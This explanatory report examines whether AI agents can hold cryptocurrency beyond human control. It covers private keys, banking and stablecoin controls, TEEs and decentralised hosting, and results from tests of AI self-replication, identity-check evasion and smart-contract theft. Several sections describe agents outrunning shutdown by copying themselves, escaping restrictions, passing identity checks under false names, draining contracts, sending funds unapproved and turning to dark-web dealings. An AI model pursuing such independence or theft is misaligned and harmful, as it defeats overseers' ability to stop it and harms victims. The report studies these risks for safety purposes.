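# AI-Held Cryptocurrency: Private Keys, Blockchain Tracing and the Limits on an AI's Financial Independence

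## How cryptocurrency ownership works and where banking controls apply

Cryptocurrency is digital money that people hold and send through a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers maintain and anyone can read. Spending it requires a private key, a very large secret number. A computer program can generate one in a fraction of a second, without filling in a form or asking permission. An AI system can therefore set up a way to receive and pay out cryptocurrency by itself, which it cannot do with a bank account. It is less clear whether the AI then has money of its own, in the sense of money that nobody else can identify, block or take.

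In March 2026, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote in a post reported by Asianet Newsable that AI agents "can't open a bank account, but they can own a crypto wallet." Coinbase had launched a line of wallets for agents the month before. AI agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user with little supervision, and a wallet is the software or device that stores private keys. According to FinTech Weekly (2026), the reasoning is that agents cannot pass a bank's identity checks, whereas a wallet needs only a key, which requires no identity.

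### Why a program cannot be a bank customer

The first half of Armstrong's claim is correct, at least under US law. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a federal regulation in the eCFR, requires a bank to obtain a customer's name, address, identification number and, for an individual, date of birth before opening an account. The number is usually a taxpayer number or, for foreigners, a passport number. The bank must then check enough of this information to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is, and it must have procedures for refusing or closing accounts when it cannot.

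The customer must also be a person in the legal sense. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations covers individuals, companies, partnerships, trusts, various other groups and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". A program on its own is none of these. Some groups that are not legal persons, such as civic clubs, have bank accounts, but the Code treats the individual who opens the account as the customer.

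An AI can still spend money held in a bank, because a person or company can open an account and give the AI access to it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) lists several products from card networks and payment firms that work this way. But the bank has identified the account's owner, who can cut off the AI's access.

### One payment from key to settlement

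Suppose an AI agent has to pay $20 to a company that rents out servers, and pays in a stablecoin on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. A stablecoin is a token designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Typically a company issues it: the company takes in dollars, creates the same number of tokens, and undertakes to swap them back one for one. According to the FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), stablecoins were worth $316 billion in total in October 2025, and tokens backed by ordinary currencies, nearly always the dollar, made up 95% of that. (The FATF, or Financial Action Task Force, is the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering.)

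AI agents already pay this way, in very small amounts. Anchorage Digital, a US bank that sells services for agent payments, counts about 176 million blockchain transactions by agents over a year in *Who Banks the Agents?*. The transactions totaled a little over $73 million, or about 40 cents each, and stablecoins made up 98.6% of the value.

The agent first picks a private key, *k*, at random from roughly 2^256 numbers. With so many to choose from, two users will in practice never pick the same one, so no central office has to hand out keys. The program then calculates a public key, *K* = *k* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point on a curve that Ethereum's rules specify. Multiplying here means adding *G* to itself *k* times, which the program can do in an instant by using a shortcut. The system's security depends on nobody being able to calculate *k* from *K*.

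A further calculation shortens the public key into an address, a string of letters and digits that works much like an account number. OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, defines an address as an identifier for "a potential destination" of a transfer. The agent has only the address and the key until somebody sends it tokens, which are recorded on the ledger under that address. The agent normally also needs a little ether, Ethereum's own currency, to pay the network's fees.

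To pay, the agent writes a short message containing the recipient's address, the amount, the fee it offers and a running count of its earlier transactions. It then uses the private key to sign the message, producing a signature made of two numbers. Anyone can check that the signature matches the message without learning the private key. If someone changed the amount from 20 to 200 after signing, the signature would no longer match, and the running count prevents anyone from submitting the same message twice. The signature shows only that the sender had the key. The message has no field for the sender's name or for whether a human or a program signed it.

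Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describe what happens next:

- The sender submits the signed message either to a public pool of pending transactions or privately to one of Ethereum's validators, the operators who maintain the ledger.
- Specialist firms called builders gather pending transactions into a block, generally favouring those that pay the highest fees. The major builders produced about 79% of the blocks in the economists' sample.
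- Ethereum's software chooses one validator at random to propose the next block. Through an intermediary, this proposer learns who built each candidate block and how much it will pay, but not which transactions are in it.
- Other validators check that the block follows the rules (for instance, that nobody has spent the same funds twice) and add it to the chain. The payment is final within about fifteen minutes. A payment with too low a fee may never get in at all.

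Because the agent is paying in a stablecoin, the payment also goes through a smart contract, a program on the blockchain that can hold and send cryptocurrency by fixed rules. The stablecoin's contract keeps a table of addresses and balances. It checks that the agent's address has at least 20 tokens, subtracts 20 from that balance and adds 20 to the server company's. The issuer can also write a block list into the contract, which makes any payment to or from a listed address fail even if the signature is valid.

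The ledger now permanently shows everyone both addresses, the amount and the time. The design requires this openness because, as Brownworth and colleagues point out, validators could not confirm who has what if they could not see it.

### Holding the key and leaving it with an exchange

The agent in this example has self-custody, meaning it holds the private key itself. Many people instead use an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrencies for ordinary money or other cryptocurrencies. An exchange usually keeps its customers' private keys and signs payments for them, so a customer has a login and a claim on the company.

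The SEC's *Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, a bulletin from staff at the US securities regulator, compares the risks of holding your own keys with those of using a custodian. People who hold their own keys lose their money for good if they lose the key, while those who use a custodian may lose access if hackers break into the company or it goes bankrupt. For an AI, the more important difference is that an exchange holding the keys can refuse to sign a transaction. An exchange with proper identity checks would also ask the AI for the same documents as a bank, so the AI would face the same obstacle at either one.

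Self-custody is also weaker for a program than for a person. A person can keep a key in a "cold" wallet that never touches the internet, such as the USB drive or sheet of paper that SEC staff describe. An agent that signs its own payments needs the key, or a device that signs with it, within reach of a running computer, and somebody administers that computer. The network checks only that a payment was signed with the right key, although the SEC staff bulletin tells investors that their keys prove their ownership. Anyone who copies the key can therefore spend the money as the first holder could, and the ledger doesn't show which of them did. If a developer kept a copy of the agent's key, or can read it off the server, the agent controls the money only for as long as the developer leaves it alone.

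### Where a bank can step in

Apart from cash, ordinary money moves through institutions. Marino and Juels describe these institutions as a chokepoint where banks and governments can monitor payments, stop them or freeze accounts. A private key affects each of these powers differently.

A bank can identify a payer because account-opening rules require it to check its customers' identities. Nobody does this check when a program creates a cryptocurrency address. The check is required only when the money passes through a regulated firm.

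A bank can also delay a payment. In the UK, regulations that took effect on 30 October 2024 let payment firms hold an outgoing transfer for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), published by the FCA, the UK's financial regulator, explains that the firm should use the time to contact the payer or others, such as the police. Ethereum has no one responsible for holding and checking suspicious payments. A builder or proposer can leave a payment out of its own blocks, but this does little to stop the payment as long as another will include it.

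Banks can often reverse a payment that went to the wrong place, but on a blockchain the sender depends on the recipient to return the money. Marino and Juels give the example of an agent named Lobstar Wilde, which meant to tip someone about $100 and sent tokens worth $450,000. Ethereum has undergone at least one rollback, but that remedy is not available to an ordinary payer.

Finally, a bank can freeze an account. OFAC (2021) requires US firms that hold a sanctioned party's virtual currency to block it and to report it within 10 business days and every year after that. These firms can block the currency because they control it. No firm can freeze bitcoin or ether when the payer holds the key, but the issuers of most stablecoins can block an address through the stablecoin's contract.

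An agent that sends ether from its own address to another self-custody address therefore escapes all four powers during that transfer. If it sends a typical stablecoin, it escapes three. The FATF acknowledges this gap, which exists because its standards place duties mainly on intermediaries and a transfer between two self-custody wallets has none. The rules and the gap developed around human users, but the gap applies to an AI in much the same way because the network checks signatures without testing what produced them.

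Controls apply again where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money, some stablecoin contracts allow funds to be frozen, and a public ledger can expose the people behind the addresses. Marino and Juels argue that none of a bank's controls are viable on a blockchain "by design". That is too strong as a description of the whole system, and they concede much of this themselves.

### The firms around the ledger

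Much therefore depends on a handful of services that sit between the blockchain and the rest of the economy.

An off-ramp is a service that turns cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Exchanges are the most familiar kind, but brokers and cash machines can also be off-ramps. A holder needs one to buy from a seller who does not accept cryptocurrency.

Financial firms have a legal duty to check their customers' identities, often called "know your customer" or KYC. The U.S. Treasury's *Report to Congress from the Secretary of the Treasury on Innovative Technologies* (2026) explains that firms that exchange, transfer or hold digital assets for others generally have anti-money-laundering duties similar to those of other financial firms. It adds that they may have to collect and share details of both the sender and the receiver for transfers of $3,000 or more. It also acknowledges that some countries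 have weak rules or none, and that some firms ignore the rules that apply to them.

Tracing firms sell software that groups addresses that probably share an owner, attaches names to some of them and flags payments linked to crime. They combine the public ledger with other information, such as IP addresses and data about devices. Their conclusions often rest on probabilities, and the U.S. Treasury notes that financial firms use these tools to supplement other checks.

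Mixers pool coins from many users so that an observer cannot easily tell which deposit funded which withdrawal. North Korean hackers and ransomware gangs use them, but so do people who want to keep their wealth, business payments or donations private. Some mixers are companies, while others, such as Tornado Cash, are smart contracts.

### Four questions about financial independence

An AI, like a person, is financially independent if it can hold, move and spend money without others being able to identify it, block its payments or take its funds. It can have some of these abilities without the others, so the original question is easier to answer as four separate questions.

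Whether an AI can keep its cryptocurrency depends on who else can read or copy the private key, and on whether an issuer can freeze the tokens.

An AI agent needs a valid signature to move cryptocurrency, but the signature may not be enough. Someone also has to include the payment in a block, and if the payment is in a stablecoin, the stablecoin's contract has to accept it. An agent with full control of its key could therefore hold tokens that it cannot send.

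A blockchain address doesn't include its owner's name, but its whole transaction history is public. A single connection between an AI's address and something identifiable, such as an exchange account or a server bill, may be enough to attach a name to payments made long before.

An AI mainly needs to buy computing power, and for some purposes human labour. The server company in the example accepted a stablecoin, so the agent did not need a bank. If the company had insisted on a bank transfer, the agent would have needed an off-ramp, a service that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. A compliant off-ramp would first have asked for a name, an address and a date of birth.

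## Arguments that private keys would free an AI from banks, and the replies

People who want AI agents to have their own cryptocurrency and people who fear it mostly agree about what a private key makes possible. In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) wants agents to take part in the economy as equals of humans, and argues that blockchains suit them because anyone can join without permission, payments settle without a trusted middleman, and machines can pay each other tiny sums. Marino and Juels conclude that much the same features would make a harmful AI unusually hard to stop.

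### Marino and Juels's argument

Their position paper is based on four properties of blockchains: sovereignty, immutability, pseudonymity and trustless transactions. They use these properties to derive three new kinds of harm, which they call autonomy, anonymity and automaticity.

Sovereignty means that no bank or government has to approve a payment, and immutability means that nobody can reverse it. Usually nobody can change or delete a smart contract either. Together these properties lead to "autonomy", meaning that an AI could trade, defraud people or buy computing power, and others would struggle to stop it or undo the damage. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can still intervene, but Marino and Juels expect that an AI could learn to avoid them, for example by choosing exchanges with weak identity checks.

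The harm of "anonymity" arises because the ledger is pseudonymous, showing addresses instead of names. Investigators who find a fraudulent contract may therefore be unable to tell which AI wrote it and should be switched off. They may not even realise that an AI was involved, which would make it hard to measure how common the problem is.

"Automaticity" comes from trustless transactions. A smart contract can hold a payment and release it automatically once it receives confirmation that a job is done, so buyer and seller don't need to trust each other or rely on a court. An AI could use such contracts to hire criminals who would otherwise worry about not getting paid. It could also buy from honest suppliers who don't know their customer is an AI.

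Marino and Juels use one example to illustrate all three harms. A human tells an agent to increase its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a smart contract that works as a pyramid scheme. The contract could be very difficult to remove, so it keeps drawing in victims, and the agent keeps collecting the proceeds. Investigators struggle to connect the contract to the agent. The agent then bets on the deaths of politicians in a prediction market and publishes another contract offering a bounty for killing them. That contract might attract a killer long after someone has shut the agent down.

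The example shows that an AI could do lasting financial harm without being financially independent. A contract that keeps taking deposits after the AI that wrote it has stopped running is a serious problem for the victims, but no AI is left to spend the money.

Marino and Juels concede, under the heading "Alternate views", that their four properties have gaps. Exchanges, stablecoin controls and the openness of the ledger all weaken these properties, and some contracts have "escape hatches" that let somebody change or stop them. Marino and Juels say that these gaps would make the harms milder, and that many of their proposed defences depend on them. Those defences include spending limits, wallets that need a human's signature as well as the agent's, and kill switches for contracts. They also allow that AI safety may turn out to be tractable.

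These are large concessions, but the four properties describe only what happens on a blockchain. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how far an AI can keep its money on one and buy from suppliers who accept payment there.

### Does a wallet make an agent autonomous?

Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) share some of this worry in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a multi-university research group. Juels is one of the survey's two editors, so it is not a fully independent check on the position paper. The survey introduces the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for AI agents that nobody can shut down and that may have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone might release such an agent deliberately, or an agent built for ordinary work might escape its restrictions and copy itself elsewhere. The survey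 leaves open how anyone would detect and stop one on a network where no single party has the authority to intervene.

Yet the same survey lists as a misconception the idea that a wallet lets an agent earn, spend and "survive" on its own. It bases this on a distinction between two kinds of autonomy. An agent has *intelligence autonomy* if it acts on its own perception and learning instead of following fixed rules. A program has *execution autonomy* if it resists tampering, censorship and shutdown. Current AI agents have considerable intelligence autonomy, but the administrator of an ordinary server can still turn them off. A wallet doesn't increase either kind of autonomy. It provides automation, which means the agent can make payments without a human approving each one, and programs can also do this through ordinary financial companies.

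Suppose an agent has a million dollars' worth of ether and runs on a single rented server. If the server company closes the account, the ether stays at its address, but the agent stops running and cannot sign a payment for a new server. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call this a choke point because shutting down the machine can disable the agent however much it holds.

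Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raised a related objection in February 2026, after a developer announced a supposedly sovereign AI agent called Automaton. His reply began "Bro, this is wrong," according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates*. CryptoRank reports that Buterin thought the claim of sovereignty was inaccurate because the agent ran on infrastructure from OpenAI and Anthropic.

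The survey's point refutes the advertising claim that a wallet is enough. It is a weaker objection to Marino and Juels, who worry about an agent that has a wallet and also runs somewhere nobody controls. Self-custody removes the bank, which is one of the parties that could stop an agent from paying. Allen and colleagues themselves say that blockchains can resist censorship. How much the AI gains depends on which parties can still stop its payments, and that varies with where the AI runs and how it stores its key.

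### An AI on a rented server

An AI that runs a large model usually needs more computing power than a phone or laptop has, so its key is often stored on somebody else's machine. Besides the developer, staff at the server company or a hacker who breaks in may then be able to read the key from the machine's memory or disk.

A post on the Ethereum research forum, *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, discusses ways to protect the key on a machine that the user does not trust. One is to split the key into shares held by different machines. The machines agree on a payment and sign it jointly without assembling the whole key, so a thief who breaks into one machine gets nothing useful. But the user has to run several copies of the agent, and most of the machines must remain secure.

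A reply to the post recommends using a cloud company's key service instead. The agent asks the service for a signature and never sees the key, and the user can restrict what the agent may do. This is sensible protection for a person who has lent money to an AI. It also lets the person and the cloud company refuse a payment, much as a bank could.

Several parties can stop the AI itself. The server company can end the rental, and whoever opened the account can cancel it. If the agent relies on a model that another company runs, that company can also stop the agent. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) points out that banning an account can halt an agent instantly. An agent that uses a model with published weights, which anyone can download and run, does not depend on the model's developer in this way, but it still needs a computer.

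Any of these parties could also make the money inaccessible by accident. If the company wipes a server that held the only copy of the key, nobody can spend the coins again. A backup prevents this, but it is also another copy that someone could find.

Qu and colleagues propose a way around the choke point, which is for the agent to run on many machines. They describe four levels of independence. An agent at Level 1 depends on a human sponsor for money and computers. At Level 2 it pays its own way but depends on one host. At Level 3 it rents new machines and copies itself onto them, and at Level 4 it also adapts its own code and strategy as conditions change. Level 3 becomes practical when

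λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

where λ_spawn is the rate at which the agent gets new copies running and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut copies down. If providers close five copies a day and the agent starts six, it persists.

Running copies on several machines helps the agent survive but complicates control of its money. If all the copies share one wallet, every machine needs the key or the power to use it, and one careless or dishonest host could empty the wallet. In the shared-wallet design that Qu and colleagues describe, the developer can also withdraw the funds. Separate wallets limit the loss from any one theft, but each copy then has to pay its own bills. Qu and colleagues expect developers to adopt shared wallets, or a system that "taxes" each copy's surplus, before fully independent wallets, because developers want the income.

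### An AI in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a sealed area of a processor that is meant to keep a program and its data secret even from the machine's administrator. This kind of trusted computing is already in everyday use, and Allen and colleagues say that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks come from systems that use it. If an AI generates its private key inside a TEE and never sends it out, the person who launched the AI should be unable to copy the key.

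Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an attempt to do this with an agent called TEE_HEE, which had an Ethereum address and an account on the social network X. To hand over the X account, the software changed the passwords from inside the TEE and removed the phone number, connected apps and open sessions, any of which could have let the developers back in. The Ethereum address was much easier to hand over. A private key can't be reset, so generating the key inside the TEE and keeping it there was enough.

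Outsiders can check the developers' claim. The processor can produce a signed statement, called an attestation, that includes a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone can build the published code, calculate its fingerprint and check that it matches the one in the attestation. The signature traces back to Intel, the chip's manufacturer.

The attestation therefore replaces trust in the developer with trust in the hardware. Allen and colleagues note that users must assume the creator did not keep a copy of the TEE's private key, and that attackers may still find flaws in the chip. A successful attack on the TEE could expose the wallet key.

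Keeping the key secret also does not keep the agent running. TEE_HEE's developers wrote that they could unplug the one machine it ran on. They had also arranged for the software to reveal the account credentials after seven days so that a human could take over. A key that never leaves a TEE has no such backup unless the designers build one in. If the hardware failed and nobody could restore its sealed data, the coins would be inaccessible.

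Others can also influence a sealed agent without taking its key. TEE_HEE sent its questions to a language model through OpenRouter, an outside service, and Nous Research said it was relying on OpenRouter to run the model faithfully. Such a service could change the answers and so influence what the agent signed. Allen and colleagues describe attacks in which outsiders plant false information in an agent's memory and get it to make unauthorised payments. The machine's operator can also interrupt a TEE and return it to an earlier state, which erases the agent's more recent memories, although the ledger would still show any payments the agent had forgotten.

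### Agents on decentralised networks

If an AI's work is spread across many TEEs owned by different people, no single owner can shut it down. Some networks let anyone rent out spare computers or hire them with cryptocurrency, and one of them, Phala, offers machines with TEEs. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design for agents that outlive their owners, describes agents on such networks as having "no human able to reach in and stop them". Its main example is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue their own tokens and use the proceeds to rent computing power from Phala.

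The evidence doesn't fully support that description. Even if nobody can read an agent's key, a human can still decide which software the next agent will run. Hu and Rong (2025) report in *Spore in the Wild* that Spore.fun's second generation received a hastily written patch after traders had exploited the launch of the first. A decentralised network also consists of machines with owners, and an agent that runs out of money can no longer run on them.

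Builders disagree about how decentralised these agents are. Hu and colleagues interviewed 13 people who had worked with them. One, a developer at a cloud provider, had built an agent with an email and X account that the developer could not access. Another, a manager at a cryptocurrency finance company, said that the models and the logic connecting them ran outside the blockchain, so the agent was "not decentralized per se". The cloud developer also described a system that governs who can update an agent. An update can require one key, signatures from several people, or a vote by a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that makes decisions through smart contracts. Whoever can update the agent may be able to replace the program that decides what to sign.

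Builders have a financial reason to keep some control. According to *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), people put agents on these networks to earn money, and the person behind each one usually has the owner keys, sets its goal and collects the surplus. The hardware can shut its owner out, but an owner who expects a profit may not want it to. Qu and colleagues reply that some people will release agents as experiments, or for ideological or malicious reasons. That seems plausible, but it is better support for a claim about a few agents than for one about the typical agent.

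### Money in a smart contract

A smart contract can hold cryptocurrency at an address that has no private key. This removes one target for thieves, but it does not give the AI control of the money. Large language models need too much computing power to run on a blockchain in the ordinary way, so the AI has to run somewhere else and send instructions to the contract. It can't hide a key in the contract either, because blockchains do not normally keep their contents confidential.

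The contract therefore needs a rule for whose instructions to follow. If it accepts anything signed with the AI's key, a thief who copies the key can still steal money, although the contract can limit how much. With a daily cap, for example, the thief could take at most $50 a day until someone replaced the key. But somebody must have the power to replace the key, and could use the same power to lock out the AI.

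The rule might instead require approval from several people or a vote by a DAO. In either case, the AI could not spend as it likes. Allen and colleagues observe that DAOs often entrust their funds to a group of signers, or to a security council that can overturn votes.

In the forum discussion of key management, one contributor suggested a more radical design in which the contract checks a mathematical proof that a particular program produced the instruction, so the AI needs no secret key to authorise the payment. Producing such proofs for AI models still takes a lot of computing power. Even if it took much less, a proof would show only that the right program ran, and an attacker who controlled the program's input might still cause it to issue a harmful instruction.

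The contract's code determines who can stop or strand the money. An owner with an emergency switch can halt payments. If the contract has no switch and no way to change its rules, nobody can halt or repair it, so a bug or a condition that can no longer be met may lock the money up permanently. If someone turns off the AI's server, the funds may remain safe in the contract, but the AI will not be running to use them.

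### From an unblockable transfer to financial independence

No bank can refuse a payment in ether that an agent signs with its own key. This means the agent can move money, but it does not show that the agent is financially independent.

The lack of a bank also makes it harder for an AI to keep its money, because a thief who has copied the private key can make a transfer that no bank will stop or reverse. The argument for independence therefore depends on the AI having exclusive control of the key, so that no developer, host, hardware maker or hacker can use it. Reading the software can establish part of this, but establishing the rest would require testing the hardware and looking at how people actually run their agents.

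An agent whose payments can't be blocked may still be identified. Payments on Ethereum are public, and if an agent's copies all pay from one wallet, finding one copy may help investigators find the others. Marino and Juels's anonymity claim assumes that investigators usually fail to connect addresses with the people, machines or services behind them. Investigators may well fail in some cases and succeed in others, and how often they succeed has to be measured because it can't be worked out from a blockchain's rules.

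To buy anything, the agent needs an income as well as a supplier that will take cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues define the break-even point for a self-funding agent as

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

The left side is the agent's expected revenue over some period. The right side is its total spending on running its model, outside tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues mention a model whose developer reported running costs of about a dollar an hour in some configurations. At that price, an agent working around the clock would need about $168 a week for the model alone. They also cite an agent that reportedly earned about $200 in one week by publishing blog posts, but one good week is little evidence that an agent can pay its bills for a year.

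### What theory can and cannot settle

Theory is a good way to establish what a protocol permits. For example, it follows from Ethereum's rules alone that a contract's creator has no special power over it unless the code provides one. Similar reasoning also rules out the claim that a wallet by itself protects an agent from shutdown.

It cannot predict what people outside the protocol will do. Cloud companies may accept cryptocurrency and still ask customers who they are. Exchanges may reject coins with a suspicious history, and governments may pressure hosts, developers or stablecoin issuers. Qu and colleagues argue that such controls would affect how common self-sufficient agents are, but not whether they can exist. They are probably right that such agents could still exist, but this leaves open how long one would last and whether it could do anything expensive.

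The law is also unsettled. In 2013 FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering rules, classed businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users. An agent that pays from its own wallet looks more like a user. Allen and colleagues say it is unclear whom the authorities would pursue if no human directs the agent's transactions.

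Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could give an agent a limited legal identity, so that it could be sued, fined and required to carry insurance. Because they recognise that this might let developers escape blame, they would still hold liable the people who enable or profit from the agent. They also want authorities to be able to freeze or seize its funds, which fits poorly with their earlier point that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. A court could order a stablecoin issuer or an exchange to freeze the money, but if the agent holds ether with a key that only it can use, there may be no one who can carry out the order.

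## AI agents with wallets: test results and deployed systems

A program that can generate a private key still has to get coins into the wallet and keep them there. Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI models can obtain and manage money, nearly always in closed test environments, and the models' scores have risen fast. Developers have also given agents wallets containing real money. In the best-known cases, a human held the key, could replace it, or ran the machine that used it.

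### The 2023 Bitcoin wallet test

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran an early test. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) examined how close AI was to what they call autonomous replication and adaptation. A system with this ability can make money, spend it on computing power, install itself on new machines and change its approach when a plan fails. They built four agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each one 12 tasks that they considered easier than the full ability would require.

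One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet ready to send and receive payments. All four agents failed. Two could not debug their own commands or programs, and another kept trying to use administrator commands when it needed a different approach. The fourth created a wallet but got stuck in a loop trying to work out how to access its credentials, so it could have received bitcoin but had no way to spend it.

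The agents did little better at renting a server and installing a language model on it. The researchers counted one agent as partly successful because it set up a large server and downloaded relevant software. The other three failed. When a model refused part of a task, a human overseer replaced the refusal with an agreement to carry on, because the aim was to measure ability, not willingness. Most later tests also measure only what a model can do when someone tells it to.

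These results are now out of date, because current models can easily write the short script needed to make a Bitcoin key and address. Kinniment and colleagues warned at the time that their tests could not rule out far more capable agents in the near future.

### RepliBench and identity checks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a larger set of tests, RepliBench. It covers the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet: obtaining a model's weights and computing power, installing copies and keeping them running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time.

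Some of the tasks involve passing the "know your customer" checks that financial services require. The report's 60% score combines all 11 evaluations, so it is not the pass rate for identity checks alone. When AISI introduced RepliBench in April 2025, it said models struggled with these checks. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it had tested by then, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when given ten attempts at each.

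An AI that reliably failed identity checks would have to use cryptocurrency or a human's account. If it could pass them under a false name, it could open an account at a bank or an exchange and would have less need to hold its own private keys. The bank or exchange could then freeze the account, but might not do so until somebody noticed the fraud.

The strongest models were better at the early stages, obtaining computing power and money, than at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access. If that pattern held outside the laboratory, an AI would find it easier to get money than to keep itself running. AISI cautions that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also found no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being asked. Its report covers only models released up to October 2025, and later ones are considerably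 more capable.

### Keeping a business solvent

RepliBench tests whether a model can complete particular steps, not whether it can manage money for months. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from a group at ETH Zurich, describes a simulated economy of small businesses run by AI agents. Many of the businesses went bankrupt. Some of the trouble came from ordinary coordination failures between agents, which can also ruin companies with human managers.

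Under financial pressure from the losses, the agents chose different tools to recover the money, often harmful ones such as dark-web dealings. The group first ran its experiments with the models available when it submitted the paper, then repeated them in December 2026 with 16 newer models, including two altered to remove their refusals.

A simulated supply chain is a poor basis for estimating the exact odds that a real agent would run out of money, because an agent that only had to pay for its own server would have a simpler job than one managing suppliers and customers. Still, the bankruptcies are evidence against assuming that an agent will keep growing its starting balance. They also suggest that an agent short of money may be more dangerous than one with plenty.

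### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

An AI could also steal coins. Smart contracts are an obvious target, because a flaw in a contract's code can let an outsider take the money it holds. Several groups have measured how often AI agents can do this on private copies of a blockchain, where no real funds are at risk.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. It was a project of the research training programme MATS and the Anthropic Fellows program. Ten AI models, with up to eight attempts at each contract, together exploited 207 (51%) and took $550.1 million in simulated funds.

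Models may have read about some of these attacks during training, so the researchers looked separately at contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together succeeded on 19 of them, about 56%, for a total of up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded on 13 of the 20 most recent, worth $3.7 million. But two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million, so the total reflects how much money those two held more than what an agent could expect to earn.

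The researchers also ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each agent found two previously unknown flaws, worth $3,694 in all. Running GPT-5 cost $3,476 in model fees, leaving $218, or $109 per successful exploit. That would just meet Qu and colleagues' break-even condition for a self-funding agent, if the agent had no other expenses.

Even that small surplus might have gone to someone else. While the researchers were arranging to rescue the funds in one contract, an anonymous volunteer recovered them and returned them to their owners. A real attacker drained about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the AI found the flaw. An agent that supported itself by theft would be competing with human thieves, human rescuers and other agents.

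Two months later, OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a benchmark, built with the cryptocurrency investment firm Paradigm, that uses 117 serious flaws human auditors had found. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% when told to drain funds, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. OpenAI notes that most of the flaws came from auditing competitions, and that heavily used contracts receive more scrutiny and may be harder to attack.

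*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested that point by running five agents on 22 real incidents. The best agent had scored 61.1% on EVMbench's own tasks, but none of the 110 attempts on the real incidents made a profit, even with six hours for each. Lack of time is unlikely to fully explain this, because Xiao and colleagues allowed only one hour and still had many successes with real incidents. They did allow more attempts per contract, and the choice of incidents probably matters too. The results differ too much for a single percentage to describe how good AI agents are at theft.

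The largest test came in June 2026. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 541 real incidents for *CyberChainBench* and used 200 of them to measure how well AI agents could carry out exploits. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, scored 43.7%, where 100% would mean matching the original attacker's profit in every case. It took $57.4 million in simulated funds and cost $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with published weights that its developer cannot withdraw, scored 36.6% and cost 37 cents per case.

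However, Huang and colleagues told these agents which function in the contract was faulty and what type of fault it had. When agents had to find this out for themselves, the best score was 37.5%. An unaided thief would have to both find the fault and exploit it.

The smart-contract scores above probably understate what the best current models could do without restrictions, because stronger models have appeared since. According to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a general test of writing exploits in September 2026, and OpenAI restricted the public version to reviewing and repairing code.

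An AI could probably steal cryptocurrency, at least occasionally. It might not be able to spend the proceeds, though, because a theft from a smart contract is recorded on the public ledger as soon as it happens.

### Who held the keys in the public cases

In these tests, researchers gave the agents their targets. Deployed agents with wallets show what happens with less supervision, although much of the information about them comes from the people who run them.

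Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X, became famous in 2024 as an AI that had made a fortune. In July, the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after a conversation on the site. In October, an anonymous person launched a token called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts. The bot promoted the token, admirers sent the bot large quantities of it, and the bot's holdings were soon worth more than a million dollars on paper.

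Andy Ayrey, the New Zealander who created Truth Terminal, controlled its wallet and approved its posts before they went out. The bot attracted a large sum without a job, a bank account or proof of identity, but every payment depended on Ayrey, so the case does not show that an AI can spend money on its own.

Lobstar Wilde, the agent that sent a stranger a far larger tip than it intended, had more freedom. It could send tokens without a person's approval, which is how the mistake in February 2026 got through. Its developer had given it the wallet and could switch it off, but neither of these made it possible to recover the tokens.

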